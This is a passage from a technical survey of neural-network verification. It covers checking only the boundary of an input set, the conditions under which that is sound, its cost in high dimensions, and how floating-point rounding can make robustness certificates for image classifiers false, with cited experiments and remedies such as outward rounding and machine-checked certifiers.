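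The method is sound if the complement of S has no bounded piece. To see why, suppose all boundary inputs have safe outputs, but some output y in Y is unsafe. By the condition on S, a path outside S leads from y to points arbitrarily far away. Y is bounded, so the path must leave Y, and it does so at a boundary point of Y that is outside S. But every boundary point of Y is the output of a boundary point of X and therefore lies in S, which is a contradiction.

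Every convex safe set S meets this condition. For an unsafe point y and any point s in S, consider the ray from y that points directly away from s. If the ray met S, then y would lie between two points of S, and convexity would make y safe, which is a contradiction. The set of scores at which a given class has the highest score is convex because it is an intersection of half-spaces, one for each other class.

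Liang and colleagues instead require S to be simply connected, meaning that S is in one piece and every closed loop in S can shrink to a point without leaving S. In three or more dimensions this is not enough. Let S be the spherical shell of points in R^3 at distance between 1 and 2 from the origin. Any loop in the shell can slide around the hole and shrink to a point, so S is simply connected. Let N be the identity map, which a single linear layer can compute, and let X be the ball of radius 1.5 centered at the origin. The surface of X lies in S, so the method returns "safe", but the origin is in X and not in S.

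The condition is also stricter than necessary. A solid doughnut is not simply connected, because a loop around its hole cannot shrink to a point, but its complement is a single unbounded piece, so the method is sound for it. The mistake does not affect the published experiments that check a safe set, since those sets are boxes or limits on a few outputs, all of which are convex.

### Invertible networks and invertible pieces

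Some networks, such as neural ODEs, are invertible by design. A neural ODE replaces a stack of layers with a differential equation, and solving that equation backwards recovers the input. For other networks, Liang and colleagues use interval arithmetic to show that the determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives, is never zero on X.

A non-zero Jacobian determinant makes the network one-to-one near each point, and hence open. The boundary method needs only openness, so it remains sound even though the network may not be one-to-one on all of X. For example, the map from (x_1, x_2) to (e^(x_1) cos x_2, e^(x_1) sin x_2) has the determinant e^(2x_1), which is never zero, but increasing x_2 by 2π gives the same output.

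The paper's first example is a network with two inputs, five hidden units and two outputs, with the unit square as its input set. Interval bounds fail to prove safety when computed over the whole square or over its four edges. Dividing each side into 100 parts gives 10,000 small squares or 400 edge segments, and bounds computed over either set are enough to prove safety.

If the determinant is zero somewhere in X, the method can still skip part of the interior. Let A be a compact part of the interior of X on which the determinant is never zero. The boundary argument applies to A, so if the rest of X is safe, including the boundary of A, then A is safe too. Liang and colleagues divided the input square of a second network, with seven hidden units, into 40,000 cells. The determinant test succeeded on 31,473 of them. The method then had to compute outputs for only 9,071 cells, made up of the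 8,527 that failed the test and 544 that passed but touched the edge of the square.

The determinant test rules out folds between cells because it also covers the points where cells meet. Showing that the network is invertible on each cell separately would not be enough. For example, |x| is one-to-one on [−1, 0] and on [0, 1], but on [−1, 1] it folds at 0 and has its minimum there, in the interior.

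The cell counts do not include the time needed to run the test. In a third example, computing outputs for the whole input set took 47.3 seconds. Computing them for the reduced set took 25.2 seconds, but finding the part to remove took another 10.4, so the total time fell by about a quarter.

### Layers that never get wider

A homeomorphism between sets with interior points needs as many outputs as inputs, which rules out a classifier with 784 pixels and ten classes. Open maps do not have this limitation. Liang and colleagues prove that a network is an open map if it meets three conditions:

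- No layer has more units than the one before it.
- Every weight matrix has full rank.
- Every activation function is continuous and strictly monotone, like the sigmoid or the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small positive number instead of replacing them with zero.

Under the first two conditions, every linear layer maps its input space onto its whole output space, so each layer is an open map. The activation functions are also open because they are continuous and strictly monotone. The network is therefore open, since a composition of open maps is open.

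For a classifier whose score function F is open, the worst perturbation is always on the surface of the ball. Let c be the predicted class and j another class. The difference F_c − F_j is a non-zero linear function of the scores, so it is also an open map from inputs to real numbers. It sends a small open ball around any interior point x to an open set that contains its value at x. This set also contains lower values, so the difference has no minimum in the interior. The closed ball is compact, so the difference has a minimum on it, which must lie on the sphere. The margin is the smallest of these differences, so its minimum also lies on the sphere.

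If the activation functions have positive derivatives, the gradient gives the same result. By the chain rule, the gradient of F_c − F_j is a non-zero vector multiplied in turn by the transposed weight matrices and by positive derivatives. None of these steps can turn a non-zero vector into zero, so the gradient is never zero. In the opening example, however, the gradient is zero at the origin, in the middle of the island.

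The method also works on part of a network. Liang and colleagues took a sigmoid network with two inputs, hidden layers of four and three units, and two outputs. The first layer widens, so they computed interval bounds for it in the usual way. This gave a four-dimensional box, and they passed only its eight faces through the remaining layers. The computed range of the first output shrank by 5.29%, from [0.8952, 1.2753] to [0.9040, 1.2640], and that of the second by 10.11%.

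### ReLU networks

ReLUs are not strictly monotone. A ReLU sends every point in the open interval (−2, −1) to 0, so it is not an open map, and interior inputs can produce boundary outputs. For example, applying a ReLU to both coordinates of the unit disc produces a quarter disc. Its corner (0, 0) comes from every input with two non-positive coordinates, and most of these inputs are in the disc's interior. The determinant test does not apply either, because a ReLU has no derivative at zero.

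For robustness, checking the boundary can still be enough. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018) prove in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* that if no layer is wider than the input, every connected piece of every strict decision region is unbounded. This holds for ReLUs and for continuous, strictly monotone activations. For ReLUs, the proof uses the fact that making a unit's negative input more negative changes nothing in later layers, so one can keep moving in that direction without changing the scores.

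It follows that, for a network with at least two inputs, the smallest margin over a ball is again attained on the sphere, though it may also be attained inside. Suppose F_c − F_j has the value v at some point inside the ball, and let t be any number above v. In a two-class network with scores F_c and F_j + t, the second class wins at that point, and the connected piece of its region containing the point is unbounded. This piece must therefore cross the sphere, so F_c − F_j is below t somewhere on the sphere. Since this holds for every t above v, the minimum over the sphere is at most v.

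The two-neuron network from the earlier sections qualifies, because it has two inputs and two ReLUs. For the square of radius r around the origin, intervals gave the lower bound 1 − 3r on its margin. Intervals for the four edges alone give the same bound. If we halve each edge, intervals for the eight pieces improve the bound to 1 − 2r. Cutting the whole square into four smaller squares still gives 1 − 3r, and we need a grid of 16 squares to reach 1 − 2r.

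Wider networks can have islands, which are misclassified regions that don't touch the boundary of the input set, whatever their activation function. With one input and two hidden units, a ReLU network can compute the margin |x| − 0.1, which is 0.9 at both ends of [−1, 1] and −0.1 at x = 0. The margin can still dip below zero in the middle if the network uses leaky ReLUs, which are strictly monotone.

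Image classifiers are usually too wide for this. For CIFAR-10, a first layer with 16 features at each of the 1,024 pixels has 16,384 outputs, more than five times the number of inputs. A network that is narrow enough is also limited in what it can learn. Beise and colleagues show that no network this narrow can come within 1/2 of a function that is −1 at the centre of a cube and 1 on its whole boundary. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) finds that networks that are too narrow make confident predictions along paths between regions that should be separate, and warns that attackers could exploit this.

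### The gain in many dimensions

If we divide each side of a d-dimensional cube into k parts, the cube has k^d pieces. Its boundary has 2d faces with k^(d−1) pieces each, which is 2d/k times as many pieces as the whole cube. Checking just the boundary therefore saves work only if k is greater than 2d.

In two dimensions, the break-even point is k = 4, which matches the running times Liang and colleagues report. The table gives the time for the boundary divided by the time for the whole square.

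| Parts per side | Pieces, square | Pieces, boundary | Time ratio, neural ODE | Time ratio, sigmoid network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 8.94 | 3.76 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 3.32 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 25 | 20 | – | 0.77 |

The boundary method still performed better overall, because its bounds were tighter and it needed fewer pieces. For the neural ODE, it succeeded with 16 pieces of the boundary, while the whole square needed 49. Including all failed attempts, it took 516 seconds instead of 1,856.

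A cube around a CIFAR-10 image has 6,144 faces, each of dimension 3,071. A face fixes only one of the 3,072 entries, so its bounds are hardly easier to compute or tighter than bounds for the whole cube, and every face needs its own. If the cube is split into smaller boxes, the boundary has fewer boxes to check than the whole cube only when each side is split into more than 6,144 parts, which is far more than any computer could handle. This is why verifiers for images split on the signs of ReLU inputs instead. The boundary is even harder to check in other norms, since the l1 ball has 2^3072 faces and the surface of the l2 ball is curved.

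The largest networks that Liang and colleagues tested have 80 inputs and random weights. On their networks with 50 or 80 inputs, the boundary method narrowed the output ranges of DeepZ, a verifier that uses more flexible shapes than boxes, by an average of 2% to 23%. In the text they claim 25% to 40%, which disagrees with their tables. They do not report running times for these tests, although a cube with 80 inputs has 160 faces. Splitting the whole cube for the same length of time might have narrowed DeepZ's ranges by a similar amount.

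In *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025) later tested on neural ODEs whether using only the boundary of the input set gives tighter results than using the whole set. With CORA, a program that bounds the states a system can reach, the boundary approach reduced their measure of the output set's size from 1.61 to 1.15 for two inputs but took 3.6 times as long. For five inputs, the measure for one pair of outputs fell from 1.33 to 1.18, and the computation took 8.3 times as long. With their own faster method, which encloses the outputs in a box, the boundary approach halved the measure for two inputs but did not reduce it for five, probably because the extreme values already came from corners of the input box, which all lie on its boundary. They describe the boundary approach's computation as growing linearly with the dimension. The number of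 faces does grow linearly, but the number of pieces does not once the faces have to be split.

The same researchers' newer verifier splits whole boxes by default. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026) report in *TNODEV* that it proved a 12-dimensional model of a cart balancing a pole safe in 56 seconds, using 32 boxes. The boundary method of Liang and colleagues needed no splits on a 12-dimensional cart-pole model but took about 7,400 seconds. The comparison is rough because the computers, and possibly the safety limits, were different. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, handle ReLU networks by examining the boundary of a region that the network defines, not the boundary of the input set.

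## Certificates in finite-precision arithmetic

The theorems behind certificates treat inputs, weights and scores as real numbers. A computer stores them with a limited number of digits and rounds the result of almost every operation. A certificate can therefore be wrong even if its theorem is correct. The program that computes the radius may return too large a value, or the running network may produce different scores from the one the verifier analysed.

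### Rounding

Networks usually run in float32, a format with 24 significant binary digits. Rounding the result of one operation introduces a relative error of at most u = 2^-24, about 6 × 10^-8, unless the result is too large or too small for the format. For float16, u = 2^-11, and for float64, u = 2^-53.

Rounding makes the order of additions matter. Just above 2^24, neighbouring float32 numbers are 2 apart, so 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24. Computing (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 therefore gives 0, while (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 gives 1.

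Rounding can also destroy properties that proofs rely on. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of the activation function x/(|x| + 1), which always increases with x in real arithmetic. In float32 it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003, because the denominator rounds up. Rounding can similarly move the scores of two extremely close inputs apart by much more than the network's Lipschitz constant in real arithmetic allows.

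### Eight brightness steps or seven

In an 8-bit image, each entry can change by up to 8 brightness steps within the closed infinity-norm ball of radius 8/255, but by at most 7 within the open ball. An entry far enough from both ends of the brightness range can therefore take 17 values in the closed ball and 15 in the open one. For a CIFAR-10 image with only such entries, the closed ball contains about 10^167 times as many images as the open ball. A certificate that covers only changes strictly smaller than 8/255 covers none of the additional images.

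Storing the pixels in float32 adds another problem, because the format cannot represent k/255 exactly unless k is 0 or 255. The stored values of 120/255 and 128/255 are about 3 × 10^-8 further apart than 8/255, so even the closed ball of radius 8/255 around the first excludes the second, although they differ by eight steps. Certifying a slightly larger radius, such as 8.01/255, solves both problems and still excludes changes of nine steps.

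The usual l2 radius of 0.5 does not have this problem. In units of one brightness step, the squared l2 distance between two 8-bit images is a whole number. The radius is 127.5 steps, and its square is 16,256.25, so no 8-bit image lies exactly on the surface of the ball around another.

### Computed radii that are too large

A linear classifier has the exact l2 radius |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_2, but a program rounds the products, the sums, the square root and the quotient when computing it. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for inputs within the computed radius that receive a different prediction. They measured distance in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which can round it down, and also computed a guaranteed upper bound on it. Only the upper bound can confirm that an input lies inside the ball.

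| Classifiers | Success, ordinary distance | Success, upper bound on distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, up to 100 inputs | about 50% | about 5% |
| Most vulnerable of 45 linear MNIST classifiers | 23.24% | 0.16% |

The attacks on neural networks used only Euclidean distance. Each attack first found an adversarial example, then ran a verifier on a ball around the original input that was large enough to include the example. A mixed-integer verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 MNIST images for a normally trained network with 100 hidden units. The verifier β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images for a network with one hidden unit. Against randomized smoothing, the attack success rate reached 21%, although the stated failure probability was 0.1%, because that probability covers sampling error but not rounding.

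The success rates measure how often a radius is too large but not by how much. Jin and colleagues tested inputs at the very edge of the ball, where a tiny error in the radius is enough for an attack to succeed. In one MNIST example, the error was in the 13th decimal place. Their largest error, about 1,000, came from a classifier with deliberately extreme numbers. Its radius was about 3 × 10^16, so the relative error was only about 3 parts in 10^14.

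Ordinary images rarely lie so close to the edge of a ball whose radius was fixed in advance. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found false certificates from two verifiers, but had to adjust the brightness of test images to do so, according to Jin and colleagues.

### Safety margins and outward rounding

The simplest remedy is to subtract a small amount from every computed radius. No fixed amount works for all classifiers, because rounding errors grow with the number of operations and the size of the numbers. Jin and colleagues report that it is easy to construct a linear classifier that has adversarial examples within the computed radius even after 0.1 is subtracted from it. A fixed amount may be enough for one classifier and a limited range of inputs, but choosing it requires bounding the rounding error.

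Outward rounding computes such a bound automatically. It replaces every number with an interval, and after each operation it rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. With three decimal places, for example, 2/3 becomes [0.666, 0.667]. The final interval contains the exact radius, so its lower end is safe to report. Jin and colleagues prove this for any certificate that is sound in real arithmetic and uses only operations that have such interval versions. With outward rounding, the success rate of their attack on random linear classifiers fell to zero.

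The theorem guarantees that the reported radius is no larger than the radius exact arithmetic would give, but it does not bound the network's own rounding errors.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) avoid rounding in the certifier by computing with exact fractions. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a tool for checking proofs about code. For each rival class, the program tests whether the gap in scores is strictly larger than ε times a Lipschitz constant for that gap. Dafny checked that if all these tests succeed, every real-valued input in the closed l2 ball of radius ε around the original input gets the same prediction.

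The Lipschitz constants depend on how much each weight matrix M can stretch a vector. A common way to estimate this approaches the true value from below, which is unsafe for a certificate. The Dafny program uses Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. Starting with M_0 = M, it computes

M_{k+1} = M_k^T M_k,

and after n steps its upper bound is ‖M_n‖_F^(1/2^n), where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The 2 by 2 identity matrix does not stretch vectors at all, so the true value is 1. The bound is 1.414 at the start, 1.189 after one step and 1.0002 after eleven. The program shortens the fractions between steps to keep them manageable, and adds a bound on the resulting error.

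The certifier accepted 95.74% of MNIST test images at radius 0.3, 0.02 percentage points less than an unverified program by Leino and colleagues. For CIFAR-10, computing the Lipschitz constants took 19 hours, after which checking each image took about 8 milliseconds.

Checking the code also guards against ordinary programming errors. Tobler and colleagues found that the unverified program wrongly certified any input whose scores were all tied, at every radius. A second error made it underestimate some Lipschitz constants. For a specially modified MNIST network, it reported that 98.42% of test images were correctly classified and certified at radius 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

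The proof assumes a few standard mathematical facts, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and covers only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. It also models the network in real arithmetic, and Tobler and colleagues state that the guarantee does not cover the network's own floating-point errors.

### Deployed networks that differ from the verified one

*No Soundness in the Real World* calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the network in real arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for the network that actually runs. How the two networks differ depends on the precision, hardware and software. *TAO* (2025) lists several reasons the same network can even give different results on different runs, including changes in the order of parallel sums and in how the computer schedules its work. Special software libraries can make the results reproducible, but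 they slow computation considerably and require considerable engineering work.

Outward rounding does not guarantee that a verifier's interval contains the deployed network's output if the order of additions is unknown. Suppose a verifier computes 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 in float32 from left to right. Every step is exact, so the interval is [2, 2]. If the deployed network instead starts with 2^24 and adds the ones separately, rounding discards each one and the final sum is 0, which lies outside the verifier's interval.

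To test existing verifiers, *No Soundness in the Real World* modified an MNIST network so that small rounding differences could change its predictions completely. One version had an accuracy of 0.11% on a graphics processor when PyTorch processed one image at a time, but 98.11% when it processed ten together. The paper tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images. Every configuration missed the changed predictions caused by a different precision and those caused by a rare order of additions. The rare order never occurred in the eight environments tested, but a practically sound verifier would have to allow for it.

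These networks show what someone supplying a malicious network could hide from a verifier, but they are not evidence that ordinary training produces such large differences.

### Rounding errors compared with certified radii

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* measured the problem for three normally trained networks, using certificates from the Dafny program. The paper searched for pairs of inputs where the program certified a ball around one input, but the floating-point network gave a different prediction for the other input inside that ball. It found 30 pairs per network at each precision. The table gives the l2 radii of these false certificates.

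| Format | u | Radii of false certificates | In brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 5 × 10^-4 | 4 × 10^-4 to 9 × 10^-3 | 0.1 to 2.3 |
| float32 | 6 × 10^-8 | 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6 | 0.00001 to 0.0005 |
| float64 | 1 × 10^-16 | 10^-16 to 5 × 10^-15 | below 10^-11 |

Two different 8-bit images are at least one brightness step apart, so the float32 examples cannot both be 8-bit images. The paper also reports a search around certified test images at the usual radii (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10), which found no 8-bit image that refuted a certificate. A false certificate at these radii requires rounding errors larger than both the spare margin and the amount by which the Lipschitz bound overestimates the change in margin.

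For ordinary float32 networks and 8-bit images, rounding is therefore negligible in practice at these radii. It can matter if an attacker chooses the network's parameters. The paper constructed networks with almost the same accuracy and the same Lipschitz constants but much larger rounding errors. The search then refuted 24 certificates for MNIST (0.25% of those issued), 204 for Fashion-MNIST (2.5%) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9%).

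### Certifying the floating-point network

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* also gives a certificate for the network that runs in floating point. It first bounds how far the computed scores can be from the exact ones. At each layer, the error from earlier layers grows by at most about the layer's Lipschitz constant, and the layer adds new rounding errors. Let E_0 be the resulting bound on the error in the gap between two scores at the original input, and E_ε the corresponding bound for every input in the ball. The prediction is constant if, for every rival class,

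computed gap − Lε − E_0 − E_ε > 0,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the exact gap. The calculation needs both error terms because it goes from the computed gap to the exact one at the original input, and back to the computed one at the attacked input.

The next table gives the share of test images certified, whether or not the network classifies them correctly. The last column uses tighter error bounds, which the program obtains by also running the network in float64.

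| Dataset and l2 radius | Real arithmetic | float32 | float32, tighter bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 probably comes from pessimistic error bounds, since the search found no false certificates there at this radius. With float64, the check certified the same images as real arithmetic, but with float16 it certified none. A sum of n products has a relative error bound of roughly nu when nu is small, where u is the unit roundoff. For 3,072 inputs in float16, nu is 1.5, so the bound is useless.

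The certificate covers standard rounding to the nearest representable number and includes a check that no result overflows. Its error bound holds for any order of additions, although the machine-checked proof covers only the sequential order. The certificate does not cover operations that a processor fuses or hardware with non-standard rounding. The proof assistant Rocq checked the theory, but not the Python program that does the calculations.

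### Verifying the code

Another approach is to verify the network's program code directly, including its floating-point operations, but current tools are not ready for this. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the tasks and a wrong one for 3%.

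George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, instead define networks inside Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. The same definition can use several kinds of arithmetic, and what Lean can prove depends on which one the user chooses:

| Arithmetic | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|
| Real numbers | The idealised network |
| Intervals | Bounds that contain all exact outputs, for supported operations |
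| Real numbers with rounding | Bounds on the accumulated rounding error |
| IEEE32Exec, a bit-level model of float32 | Agreement of basic operations with the rounded real results |
| Lean's built-in float32 and graphics-processor code | No proof; users must trust or test the implementation |

The proof for IEEE32Exec applies only when all results are finite. It connects two mathematical descriptions of float32, so one must still assume that a particular processor behaves like either of them. IEEE32Exec is also slow. It took about 1,212 seconds to run one step of training and testing a controller, while PyTorch took 0.015 seconds.

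TorchLean can also check certificates that other programs produce, so users do not have to trust those programs. For a linear classifier of 8-by-8 digit images, it certified 318 of 360 test images at an infinity-norm radius of 0.02. Of 30 MNIST verification problems, TorchLean's own methods proved at most 6, while an external program reported bounds sufficient to prove 13. George and colleagues count the external results as verified only after Lean has checked them. For these MNIST problems, however, the checker used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, so even the checked results rely on arithmetic that cannot be examined within Lean's logic.
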